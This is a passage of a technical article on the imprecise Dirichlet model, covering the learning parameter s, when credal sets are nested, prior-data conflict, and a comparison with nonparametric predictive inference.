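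Troffaes and Gosling do not explain their choice, but 1/s does increase with a different kind of uncertainty, the spread of each single prior. For two colours and a prior mean of 1/2, the standard deviation of the proportion of red is 0.15 when s = 10, 0.35 when s = 1 and 0.48 when s = 0.1. However, a set of concentrated priors with different means needs much more data than a set of diffuse ones before its posteriors become similar. Someone used to thinking of a diffuse prior as an uncertain one could easily overlook this and take 1/s as the index.

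Setting a minimum strength for the priors gives a nested family that grows with 1/s. If M_h contains every Dirichlet prior with a strength of at least 1/h, raising h adds weaker priors and removes none. But each set also contains arbitrarily strong priors, so every positive h produces belief inertia, meaning that the interval for a category's probability on the next draw stays at (0, 1) whatever the data.

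Troffaes and Gosling's theorems still hold despite the mistaken index, because they apply to any nested family that meets their conditions on L*, the smallest worst-case expected loss. With h = s, the IDM is nested for losses that depend on a single further draw. But the losses in the inspection problem involve terms such as (1 − r)^250, the chance that all 250 animals are healthy, and the nesting can fail for predictions about more than one draw.

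### Predictions about several draws

The sets of priors for two different values of s have no member in common. The exponents in a Dirichlet density are st_k − 1, and for K colours they add up to s − K, so the density determines s. For two colours, the flat density belongs only to the set with s = 2. However, a credal set has the same bounds as its convex hull, so nesting depends on whether mixtures of the priors in the larger-s set include every prior in the smaller-s set.

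Walley and Bernard thought that the intervals, at least, were always nested. In 1999 they wrote that for any event about future observations the intervals are "nested and become wider as s increases". A counterexample comes from de Cooman, De Bock and Diniz (2015), in *Coherent Predictive Inference under Exchangeability with Imprecise Probabilities*. They use a coin, but a bag with two colours works the same way. Suppose it has produced one red marble and one green. The event is that the next two draws produce one of each again, in either order. Under the prior with mean t for red, its probability is

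2(1 + st)(1 + s(1 − t)) / [(2 + s)(3 + s)].

This is smallest when t approaches 0 or 1 and largest when t = 1/2, which gives the bounds

2(1 + s)/[(2 + s)(3 + s)] and (2 + s)/[2(3 + s)].

| s | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 |
| 0.1 | 0.3379 | 0.3387 |
| 0.4 | 0.3431 | 0.3529 |
| 1 | 0.3333 | 0.3750 |
| 2 | 0.3000 | 0.4000 |
| 10 | 0.1410 | 0.4615 |

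As s increases, the lower probability rises until s is about 0.41 and then falls. The intervals widen throughout, so half of Walley and Bernard's claim holds here. But the intervals for s = 0.1 and s = 0.4 do not overlap. A person with s = 0.1 would sell a bet on the event for 0.34, and a person with s = 0.4 would buy the same bet for 0.343. A third person could buy from the first and sell to the second for a guaranteed profit.

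The lower probability rises at first because increasing s has two opposing effects, and the one that raises it is stronger when s is small. A larger s reduces the uncertainty about the proportion of red under each prior. This makes a mixed pair more probable, because a bag whose proportion is uncertain might be nearly all one colour. A larger s also lets an extreme prior mean pull the estimated proportion further from one half, which makes a mixed pair less probable.

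### Whole steps and fractional steps

Between s = 1 and s = 2, the two values that people use most, the nesting holds for every gamble. Imagine drawing one more marble. Under the prior Dir(st), it has colour i with probability t_i, and Bayes' rule would then change the prior to Dir(st + e_i), where e_i adds one to the count for colour i. The average of these possible updated priors, weighted by their probabilities, is the original prior:

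Dir(st) = t₁ Dir(st + e₁) + … + t_K Dir(st + e_K).

Every distribution on the right has strength s + 1, so each prior in the set for s is a mixture of priors in the set for s + 1. For example, the flat density for two colours, which has s = 2, is the equal mixture of the densities 2θ and 2(1 − θ), which both have s = 3. Repeating the step shows that each prior is also a mixture of priors in the sets for s + 2, s + 3 and so on. The nesting also holds after updating, so the intervals for s = 1 lie inside those for s = 2 before and after any data are observed.

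For steps smaller than one, the inclusion fails. Suppose there are two colours and the prior with strength s and mean t is a mixture of priors with strength s′ = s + δ and various means u. Near θ = 0, the original density behaves like θ^(st − 1), and a component with mean u behaves like θ^(s′u − 1). If s′u were smaller than st, the component would be far larger than the original density near zero, so a mixture with even a tiny weight on such components could not equal the original density. So u cannot be below st/s′. The same argument near θ = 1 shows that u cannot be above (st + δ)/s′.

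The means u must also average to t. Numbers confined to an interval vary most when they all lie at its ends, so the variance of the means is at most

(t − st/s′) × ((st + δ)/s′ − t) = δ²t(1 − t)/s′².

The mixture needs more variance than this. Its total variance is the average variance of its components, which is the average of u(1 − u)/(s′ + 1), plus the variance of the means. For the total to equal the original variance, t(1 − t)/(s + 1), the variance of the means has to be

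δt(1 − t)/[s′(s + 1)].

The available variance is smaller than the required variance when δ(s + 1) < s + δ, which for positive s means δ < 1. For a step from s = 1 to s = 1.5 with t = 1/2, the means must lie between 1/3 and 2/3, so their variance can be at most 0.028, but the match requires 0.042. At δ = 1 the two variances are equal, and only the mixture of two updated priors attains this value.

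Longer steps also fail unless they are whole numbers, although this can no longer be seen from the variances. With x = θ/(1 − θ), the mixture matches the original density only if (1 + x)^δ is a sum of powers of x with positive coefficients and exponents between 0 and δ. This condition holds for δ = 2, where the expansion is 1 + 2x + x², but fails for δ = 1.5, where the expansion begins 1 + 1.5x + 0.375x² and the exponent 2 is already larger than δ. The same result holds for more than two colours, because merging them into two would turn a mixture that worked into a two-colour mixture already shown to be impossible.

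The separation theorem for convex sets therefore implies that every fractional step has some gamble whose intervals are not nested. This includes steps that start at s = 1 or above, where the example of the mixed pair no longer shows a violation. So the original IDM, with s as a continuous index, is not a nested family. The flaw looks small in practice, since the lower probability in that example rises by only about 0.01 before it falls.

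### A ceiling on the strength

De Cooman and colleagues repair this by replacing the priors of strength exactly s with all the Dirichlet priors of strength below s. Raising the limit s only adds priors, so the sets are nested. The lower probability of the mixed pair stays at 1/3 for every limit up to 1, and above that it decreases as in the original model. Inferences about the next draw don't change, because the intervals from weaker priors already lie inside those from stronger ones. Walley had said that letting s vary up to a limit would produce exactly the same inferences as fixing it there, but De Cooman and colleagues point out that this is true only for the next draw.

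A separate reason to treat s as a ceiling is that this version has specificity for both the next draw and longer predictions, whereas the original IDM has it only for the next draw. Suppose the person lists blue as a third colour, though no blue marble has appeared, and then learns that the next two marbles are both red or green. The prior strength left for red and green is s(t_red + t_green), which can be anything between 0 and s, so the original IDM for three colours turns into the ceiling version for two. With s = 0.4, the original model's lower probability of a mixed pair is 0.3431 if the list had only two colours and 1/3 if it also had blue.

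With h as the ceiling, the worst expected loss never falls as h rises, whatever the loss depends on. Troffaes and Gosling need this property, so the ceiling version is the right one for a problem like theirs. In this family h must be greater than 0, because no Dirichlet prior has a strength of zero. The family is vacuous about the first draw at every h, so before any data arrive, raising the ceiling affects only more complicated questions, such as whether the first two marbles will differ in colour.

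### More data or a smaller s

The width s/(n + s) falls when n rises or s falls. If the proportions in the record stay the same, new data change the interval for the next draw in the same way as moving down the family to a smaller s. Doubling the data has the same effect as halving s. For example, two red marbles in 12 draws with s = 2 give the interval [0.143, 0.286], the same as one in six with s = 1.

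But new draws usually change the proportions, and then the interval moves as well as shrinking. If red appears, its bounds become (a + 1)/(n + 1 + s) and (a + 1 + s)/(n + 1 + s). If another colour appears, they become a/(n + 1 + s) and (a + s)/(n + 1 + s). Once the record contains both red and other colours, drawing red raises both bounds and drawing another colour lowers both, so no interval for red lies inside the one just before it. In Walley's sequence with s = 2, the sixth draw moved the interval for red from [0, 0.29] to [0.125, 0.375]. Over a longer run, the old and new intervals can stop overlapping. If the first marble is blue and the next seven are not, the interval for blue moves from [0.33, 1] to [0.1, 0.3].

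Different values of the index s therefore represent different degrees of caution about the same record. A nested family can describe these differences, but it cannot describe the effect of new data, which change the record and with it the centre of the predictive set.

If the prior means are restricted, a larger s can shift the interval for the next draw as well as widen it, even when the data stay the same. Troffaes and colleagues consider an invented but realistic power network with two distribution lines, where national statistics suggest that between 10% and 20% of failures affect both lines. On the network itself, 3 of 11 failures (27%) affected both. With the prior mean limited to [0.1, 0.2], the updated interval for the proportion of double failures is [0.258, 0.267] if s = 1 and [0.227, 0.253] if s = 4. The second interval is wider and lies entirely below the first, because a larger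 s gives the national figures more weight.

Troffaes and colleagues let s range from 1 to 4 in this example, which gives [0.227, 0.267]. If only 2 of the 11 failures had affected both lines, the observed proportion of 18% would have fallen within the national range, and the interval would have been [0.160, 0.187], the same as with s fixed at 4. Letting s vary adds imprecision only when the data conflict with the prior range. Such a conflict cannot arise in the ordinary IDM, because its prior means cover everything from 0 to 1.

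Even a long record can leave some answers imprecise. With s = 1 and no red marble in 100 draws, the interval for the probability of red on the next draw is only about 0.01 wide. Bernard uses the same record to ask whether the proportion of red in the bag is above 0.001. The probability that it is above 0.001 lies between 0 and 0.905, and with s = 2 the upper bound rises to 0.995. A bag with exactly that proportion of red would produce no red marble in 100 draws about 90% of the time, so the record provides little evidence about whether the true proportion is above or below 0.001, and the answer depends almost entirely on the prior.

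## Choosing the learning parameter

Walley suggested setting s to 1 or 2, and most users of the IDM do so. Since s is the number of observations needed to halve the imprecision, one can test this advice by asking how quickly an opinion should become definite.

Few people have firm views about the value of the learning parameter s, and the answer depends on the quantity they have in mind. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability* (2014) extends the IDM to measurements and estimates the probability that a value from one population is at least as large as a value from another. The paper sets s so that one observation from each population halves the imprecision, and describes this choice as subjective. After those observations, the imprecision is s(s + 2)/(s + 1)², which equals 1/2 when s is about 0.41. The same rule gives s = 1 for the probability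 of drawing a marble of a given colour.

### Covering the answers of other methods

The usual argument for setting s to 1 or 2 is based on comparing the IDM with other methods. Bernard wants s to be just large enough for the intervals to include the results from standard objective priors and frequentist methods, because wider intervals support fewer conclusions.

The strengths of Jeffreys's prior and the uniform prior rise with the number of colours, K, so no fixed s can cover either prior for every list of colours. After Walley's six draws, for example, a uniform prior over ten colours gives blue a probability of 4/16 = 0.25, while the IDM with s = 2 gives [0.375, 0.625]. The IDM's interval would include 0.25 only if s were at least 6, and a longer list would require a larger s. Bernard does not consider this an objection to a small s, because both priors give unreasonable answers when the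 list is long.

Perks's prior leads to s = 1. It gives a category that combines J of the K colours a prior mean of J/K, so after a observations of that category in n draws, the probability of the category on the next draw is (a + J/K)/(n + 1). If there is no reason to prefer one list of colours, J/K could be any fraction between 0 and 1, and the resulting probabilities fill the IDM's interval for s = 1. Varying J and K in the same way under the uniform prior fills the whole interval from 0 to 1.

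One argument for s = 2 concerns estimating the average of a numerical quantity. Suppose the quantity takes whole-number values from 0 to 100 in a population. Before any data arrive, a uniform prior over the proportions of the 101 values gives about 95% probability to an average between 44 and 56. A prior equivalent to one observation of 0 and one of 100 instead spreads its probability evenly over averages from 0 to 100. This prior has strength 2, so the IDM contains it only if s is fixed at 2, or if s is an upper limit on prior strength and is at least 2.

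### Eight successes and two failures

Bernard's main example of the frequentist argument has ten trials with the same unknown chance of success, θ. Eight trials succeed, and the question is whether θ is above 1/2.

With s = 1, each prior acts like one extra observation, divided between success and failure. The probability that θ is at most 1/2 is highest when the extra observation counts entirely as a failure. It then equals the chance of at least eight heads in ten tosses of a fair coin, (45 + 10 + 1)/1024 = 56/1024, or about 0.055. The probability is lowest when the extra observation counts entirely as a success. It then equals the chance of at least nine heads, (10 + 1)/1024 = 11/1024, or about 0.011.

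A frequentist would calculate a p-value, the chance of a result as extreme as the observed one if θ were exactly 1/2. The answer depends on what made the trials stop, and on whether "as extreme" includes the observed result itself:

| Trials stop after | Only more extreme results | Observed result included |
|---|---|---|
| Ten trials | 11/1024 | 56/1024 |
| The eighth success | 20/1024 | 56/1024 |
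| The second failure | 11/1024 | 20/1024 |

All six values lie between the IDM's bounds of 11/1024 and 56/1024, and two of the three stopping rules produce each bound. A value of s below 1 would exclude both. The objective priors also give values inside the interval, with 20/1024 for Haldane's, about 27/1024 for Jeffreys's and 33.5/1024 for the uniform prior.

At the conventional 5% level, about 51/1024, some of these p-values lead to rejection of the hypothesis and others do not. A statistician who uses the IDM with s = 1 and requires 95% probability would suspend judgement, without needing to know why the trials stopped. With s = 2, the interval widens to [0.006, 0.113]. In 2002, Walley extended the result to a wide class of stopping rules, and Bernard calls this a strong argument for an s of at least 1.

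A. R. Thatcher came close to the same model in 1964 while studying how to predict the number of successes in future trials. Thatcher found that the frequentist upper limit always matches the Bayesian limit from a prior equivalent to one extra success, and the lower limit always matches that from a prior equivalent to one extra failure. No single prior gives both limits, so Thatcher considered using more than one. The two priors are the extremes of the IDM with s = 1. After eight successes and two failures, they give the next trial a 9/11 and an 8/11 probability of success, respectively.

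In another of Bernard's examples, which has four categories, s = 1 no longer gives an interval wide enough to cover the frequentist results. A property occurs in 8 of 12 cases in one group and 2 of 7 in a second. Fisher's exact test, the standard frequentist test for such a table, tests the hypothesis that the property is no more common in the first group. Its p-value is again different depending on whether one counts the observed table: 0.130 with it and 0.017 without it. The IDM gives the hypothesis a probability between 0.025 and 0.088 if s = 1, which excludes both p-values, and between 0.015 and 0.144 if s = 2, which includes both.

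These arguments set only a minimum for s. In 2006, Bernard listed finding a principle that would set a maximum as an open problem. The aim of covering the answers from objective priors is also questionable, since anyone who adopts the IDM because those priors depend on the list of colours has little reason to treat their answers as a standard. The arguments are more convincing as a way to avoid disputes among statisticians, because if the interval covers everyone's answer, none of them would dispute a conclusion that holds throughout it.

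### Failures that have not happened yet

Engineers who study rare failures have found s = 2 too small. Troffaes and colleagues consider a system with four identical components, in which a common cause can disable several at once. Of 36 recorded failures, 35 involved one component, one involved two, and none involved three or four. An analyst had expected these four types to make up 95%, 3%, 1.5% and 0.5% of failures. Troffaes and colleagues treat the first figure as a lower limit on the prior mean and the others as upper limits:

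| Components that fail together | Prior mean | Estimate with s = 2 | Estimate with s from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | [0.95, 1] | [0.971, 0.974] | [0.967, 0.978] |
| Two | [0, 0.03] | [0.026, 0.028] | [0.022, 0.028] |
| Three | [0, 0.015] | [0, 0.0008] | [0, 0.0033] |
| Four | [0, 0.005] | [0, 0.0003] | [0, 0.0011] |

(The paper prints 0.027 as the lower bound for two components in the last column, but its formula gives 1/46, or 0.022.)

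With s = 2, the upper estimate for triple failures is 2 × 0.015/(36 + 2), or about 0.0008, which the paper truncates to 0.0007. The estimate is a nineteenth of the analyst's 1.5%, and Troffaes and colleagues conclude that the model learns too fast when a count is zero. The record supports their conclusion, because a run of 36 failures without a triple failure would still happen about 58% of the time if triple failures made up 1.5% of all failures. Such a run is weak evidence for such a large drop.

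The steep fall comes from the shape of the prior. With s = 2 and a mean of 0.015, the prior carries the weight of only 0.03 observed triple failures. It puts 68% probability on triple failures being less than one in a million of all failures, and a small probability on much larger fractions, which keeps the mean at 0.015. Few engineers who say "about 1.5%" mean this. With s = 10, the probability of less than one in a million is still 19%.

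The problem arises when a small s is combined with a small upper limit on the prior mean. It is not an objection to s = 2 in the ordinary IDM, where the prior means can take any value. There the upper estimate for triple failures would be 2/38, or about 0.053, which is higher than the analyst's original figure.

### Two questions for an expert

Troffaes and colleagues replace the single s with a range, and find its limits by asking the analyst about imaginary data, a method they take from the statistician I. J. Good:

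- How many single failures in a row would halve your upper probability that the next failure involves several components? The answer is the upper limit of s.
- How many multiple failures in a row would halve your lower probability that the next failure involves only one component? The answer is the lower limit of s.

Both follow from the updating formula. If the upper prior mean for some type of multiple failure is t, then after m single failures its upper probability is st/(m + s), which is half of t when m = s. The same calculation applies to the lower probability of a single failure after m multiple ones.

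Troffaes and colleagues suggest an upper limit of 10 for s, because an engineer should be slow to dismiss the danger of multiple failures. They suggest a lower limit of 1, because the engineer should quickly lose confidence that components will fail singly if several keep failing together. It is much easier to judge how quickly to revise these beliefs than to choose s directly, although a different engineer might reasonably choose 5 or 20 instead of 10.

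In the table, letting s range from 1 to 10 gives the same results as fixing s at 10. The higher estimate for triple failures therefore comes from the larger s, and the lower limit of 1 has no effect on these data.

### When the data contradict the prior

The lower limit matters when the data conflict with the prior, as they did for the power network. *Generalized Bayesian Inference under Prior-Data Conflict* (Walter, 2013) studies cases where data that seem reliable point to values the prior made improbable. The prior may be wrong, or the data collection may have been faulty. Most statisticians would expect the conclusions to become more cautious, but standard Bayesian priors usually lead to an average of the prior and the data that doesn't reflect the conflict.

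For example, suppose one person starts with a beta prior of strength 10 that gives success a mean of 0.9, and then sees only one success in ten trials. Her updated distribution is a beta distribution with mean 0.5 and strength 20. A second person who starts with a mean of 0.5 and strength 10, and then sees five successes and five failures, ends up with the same distribution. The two are equally confident, even though the results were far from what the first person expected and just what the second expected.

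A credal set with a fixed s has the same fault. Take the four-component system again, with a prior mean between 0.95 and 1 for single failures, and imagine two different records of ten failures. The estimated proportion of single failures is then:

| First ten failures | s fixed at 10 | s from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All involve one component | [0.975, 1] | [0.975, 1] |
| All involve several components | [0.475, 0.5] | [0.086, 0.5] |

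With s fixed at 10, both intervals have a width of 0.025, even though the second record contradicts the prior. Letting s vary leaves the first interval unchanged and widens the second to about 0.41. Its lower end comes from s = 1, which lets the data quickly outweigh the prior, and its upper end comes from s = 10, which gives them equal weight. The wide interval is appropriate because the engineer doesn't know whether to trust the prior or the data.

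This is the best reason for using a range for s when the prior means are restricted. Walter also looks for sets of priors that become more precise than usual when prior and data agree well, which cannot happen with a simple range.

### Objections to a fixed s

Nineteen years after Bernard described the choice of s as unsettled, little had changed. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) still presents the IDM as a model with one fixed strength and varying prior means. *Towards Privacy-Aware Bayesian Networks* (Rocchi, Stella and de Campos, 2025) does tune s, but to balance privacy against precision. When a hospital publishes a statistical model of its patients, for example, an attacker may be able to work out whether a particular person was among them, so the paper proposes publishing IDM intervals instead of exact probabilities.

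If 5 of a hospital's 20 patients have a condition, s = 2 gives the interval [5/22, 7/22]. An attacker who knows s can recover the 20 from the width and then the 5 from the lower bound. Rocchi and colleagues warn that some details of the learning process must stay secret. Here s measures how much the data are deliberately blurred, so a value that suits the hospital does not indicate how ignorant anyone is.

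Other objections come from the discussion of Walley's 1996 paper, and Coolen and Augustin collect several of them. After a single red marble, the lower probability that the next is also red is 1/(1 + s), which is 1/2 for s = 1 and 1/3 for s = 2. Many people find these values too high for someone who has seen only one marble and does not know how many colours there are. Lowering the probability to 1/10 would require s = 9, far above what the comparison with p-values requires.

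Another objection is that the model assigns intervals of the same width to all events about the next draw that are neither certain nor impossible. It also does not distinguish between a new colour that someone names in advance, such as yellow, and any new colour at all.

### A model without s

Coolen and Augustin's alternative, nonparametric predictive inference, has no prior and no s. They imagine a spinning arrow on a wheel, where each colour occupies one unbroken segment of unknown size. Each of the n observations is a line from the centre of the wheel. These lines divide the wheel into n slices, and the next observation is equally likely to fall in each slice. Lines of the same colour must be adjacent because each colour has only one segment.

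Walley's six draws give three blue lines, two green and one red. The two slices between blue lines must be blue, and the slice between the green lines must be green. The other three slices lie between lines of different colours, so each could belong to either neighbour or to a colour that nobody has seen. Blue therefore has at least two slices and at most four. In general, a colour seen a times, with at least one other colour in the record, has the interval

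[(a − 1)/n, (a + 1)/n].

The two models give these intervals for the next marble:

| Next marble | IDM, s = 1 | IDM, s = 2 | Coolen and Augustin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue (seen three times) | [0.43, 0.57] | [0.38, 0.63] | [0.33, 0.67] |
| Green (seen twice) | [0.29, 0.43] | [0.25, 0.50] | [0.17, 0.50] |
| Red (seen once) | [0.14, 0.29] | [0.13, 0.38] | [0, 0.33] |
| Yellow (never seen) | [0, 0.14] | [0, 0.25] | [0, 0.17] |
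| Red or blue | [0.57, 0.71] | [0.50, 0.75] | [0.33, 0.83] |

The widths in the last column range from 0.17 to 0.50. Red's lower probability is zero because a colour must be seen twice before any slice has to belong to it. Coolen and Augustin argue that a positive value after one sighting would require an opinion about how many colours there are.

The drawback is that the answers depend on how a person records the data. If the record combines red and blue into one colour, that colour's four lines are adjacent and enclose three slices, so "red or blue" has the interval [0.50, 0.83] instead of [0.33, 0.83]. This conflicts with Walley's invariance principle. Coolen and Augustin replace it with two weaker requirements: intervals from different descriptions of the same data must overlap, and a finer description must never give a narrower interval. They defend the extra width as a trade-off for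 more detailed answers. That is reasonable for someone who has only the coarse record, but someone with the detailed record can get a narrower interval just by ignoring some of it.

Coolen and Augustin's formulas are also limited to the next observation, whereas the IDM can be used for inferences about the proportions in the bag as well, and can include prior information.

The method also relies on an arbitrary assumption, that each colour occupies only one segment. Coolen and Augustin acknowledge that without this rule, every open event would have the interval [0, 1]. The rule therefore prevents vacuous intervals, as a limit on s does, and evidence about marbles supports it no better than it supports such a limit.

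In practice the two models often perform alike. *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (Alharbi, Coolen and Coolen-Maturi, 2021) compares methods that sort cases into categories using a series of questions. The paper's new method, which uses nonparametric predictive inference throughout, is slightly more accurate than versions based on the IDM with either of two values of s.

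For data with only two outcomes, Alharbi and colleagues recommend a version that places the observations on a line instead of a wheel, because its intervals are slightly narrower. The n observations form n + 1 gaps on the line, compared with n slices on the wheel, and the next observation is equally likely to fall in each gap. After eight successes in ten trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is in [7/10, 9/10] with the wheel and [8/11, 9/11] with the line. The line's interval is the same as the IDM's with s = 1. A statistician who gives up s to avoid an arbitrary choice must still choose between the line and the wheel, and choosing the line amounts to setting s = 1.
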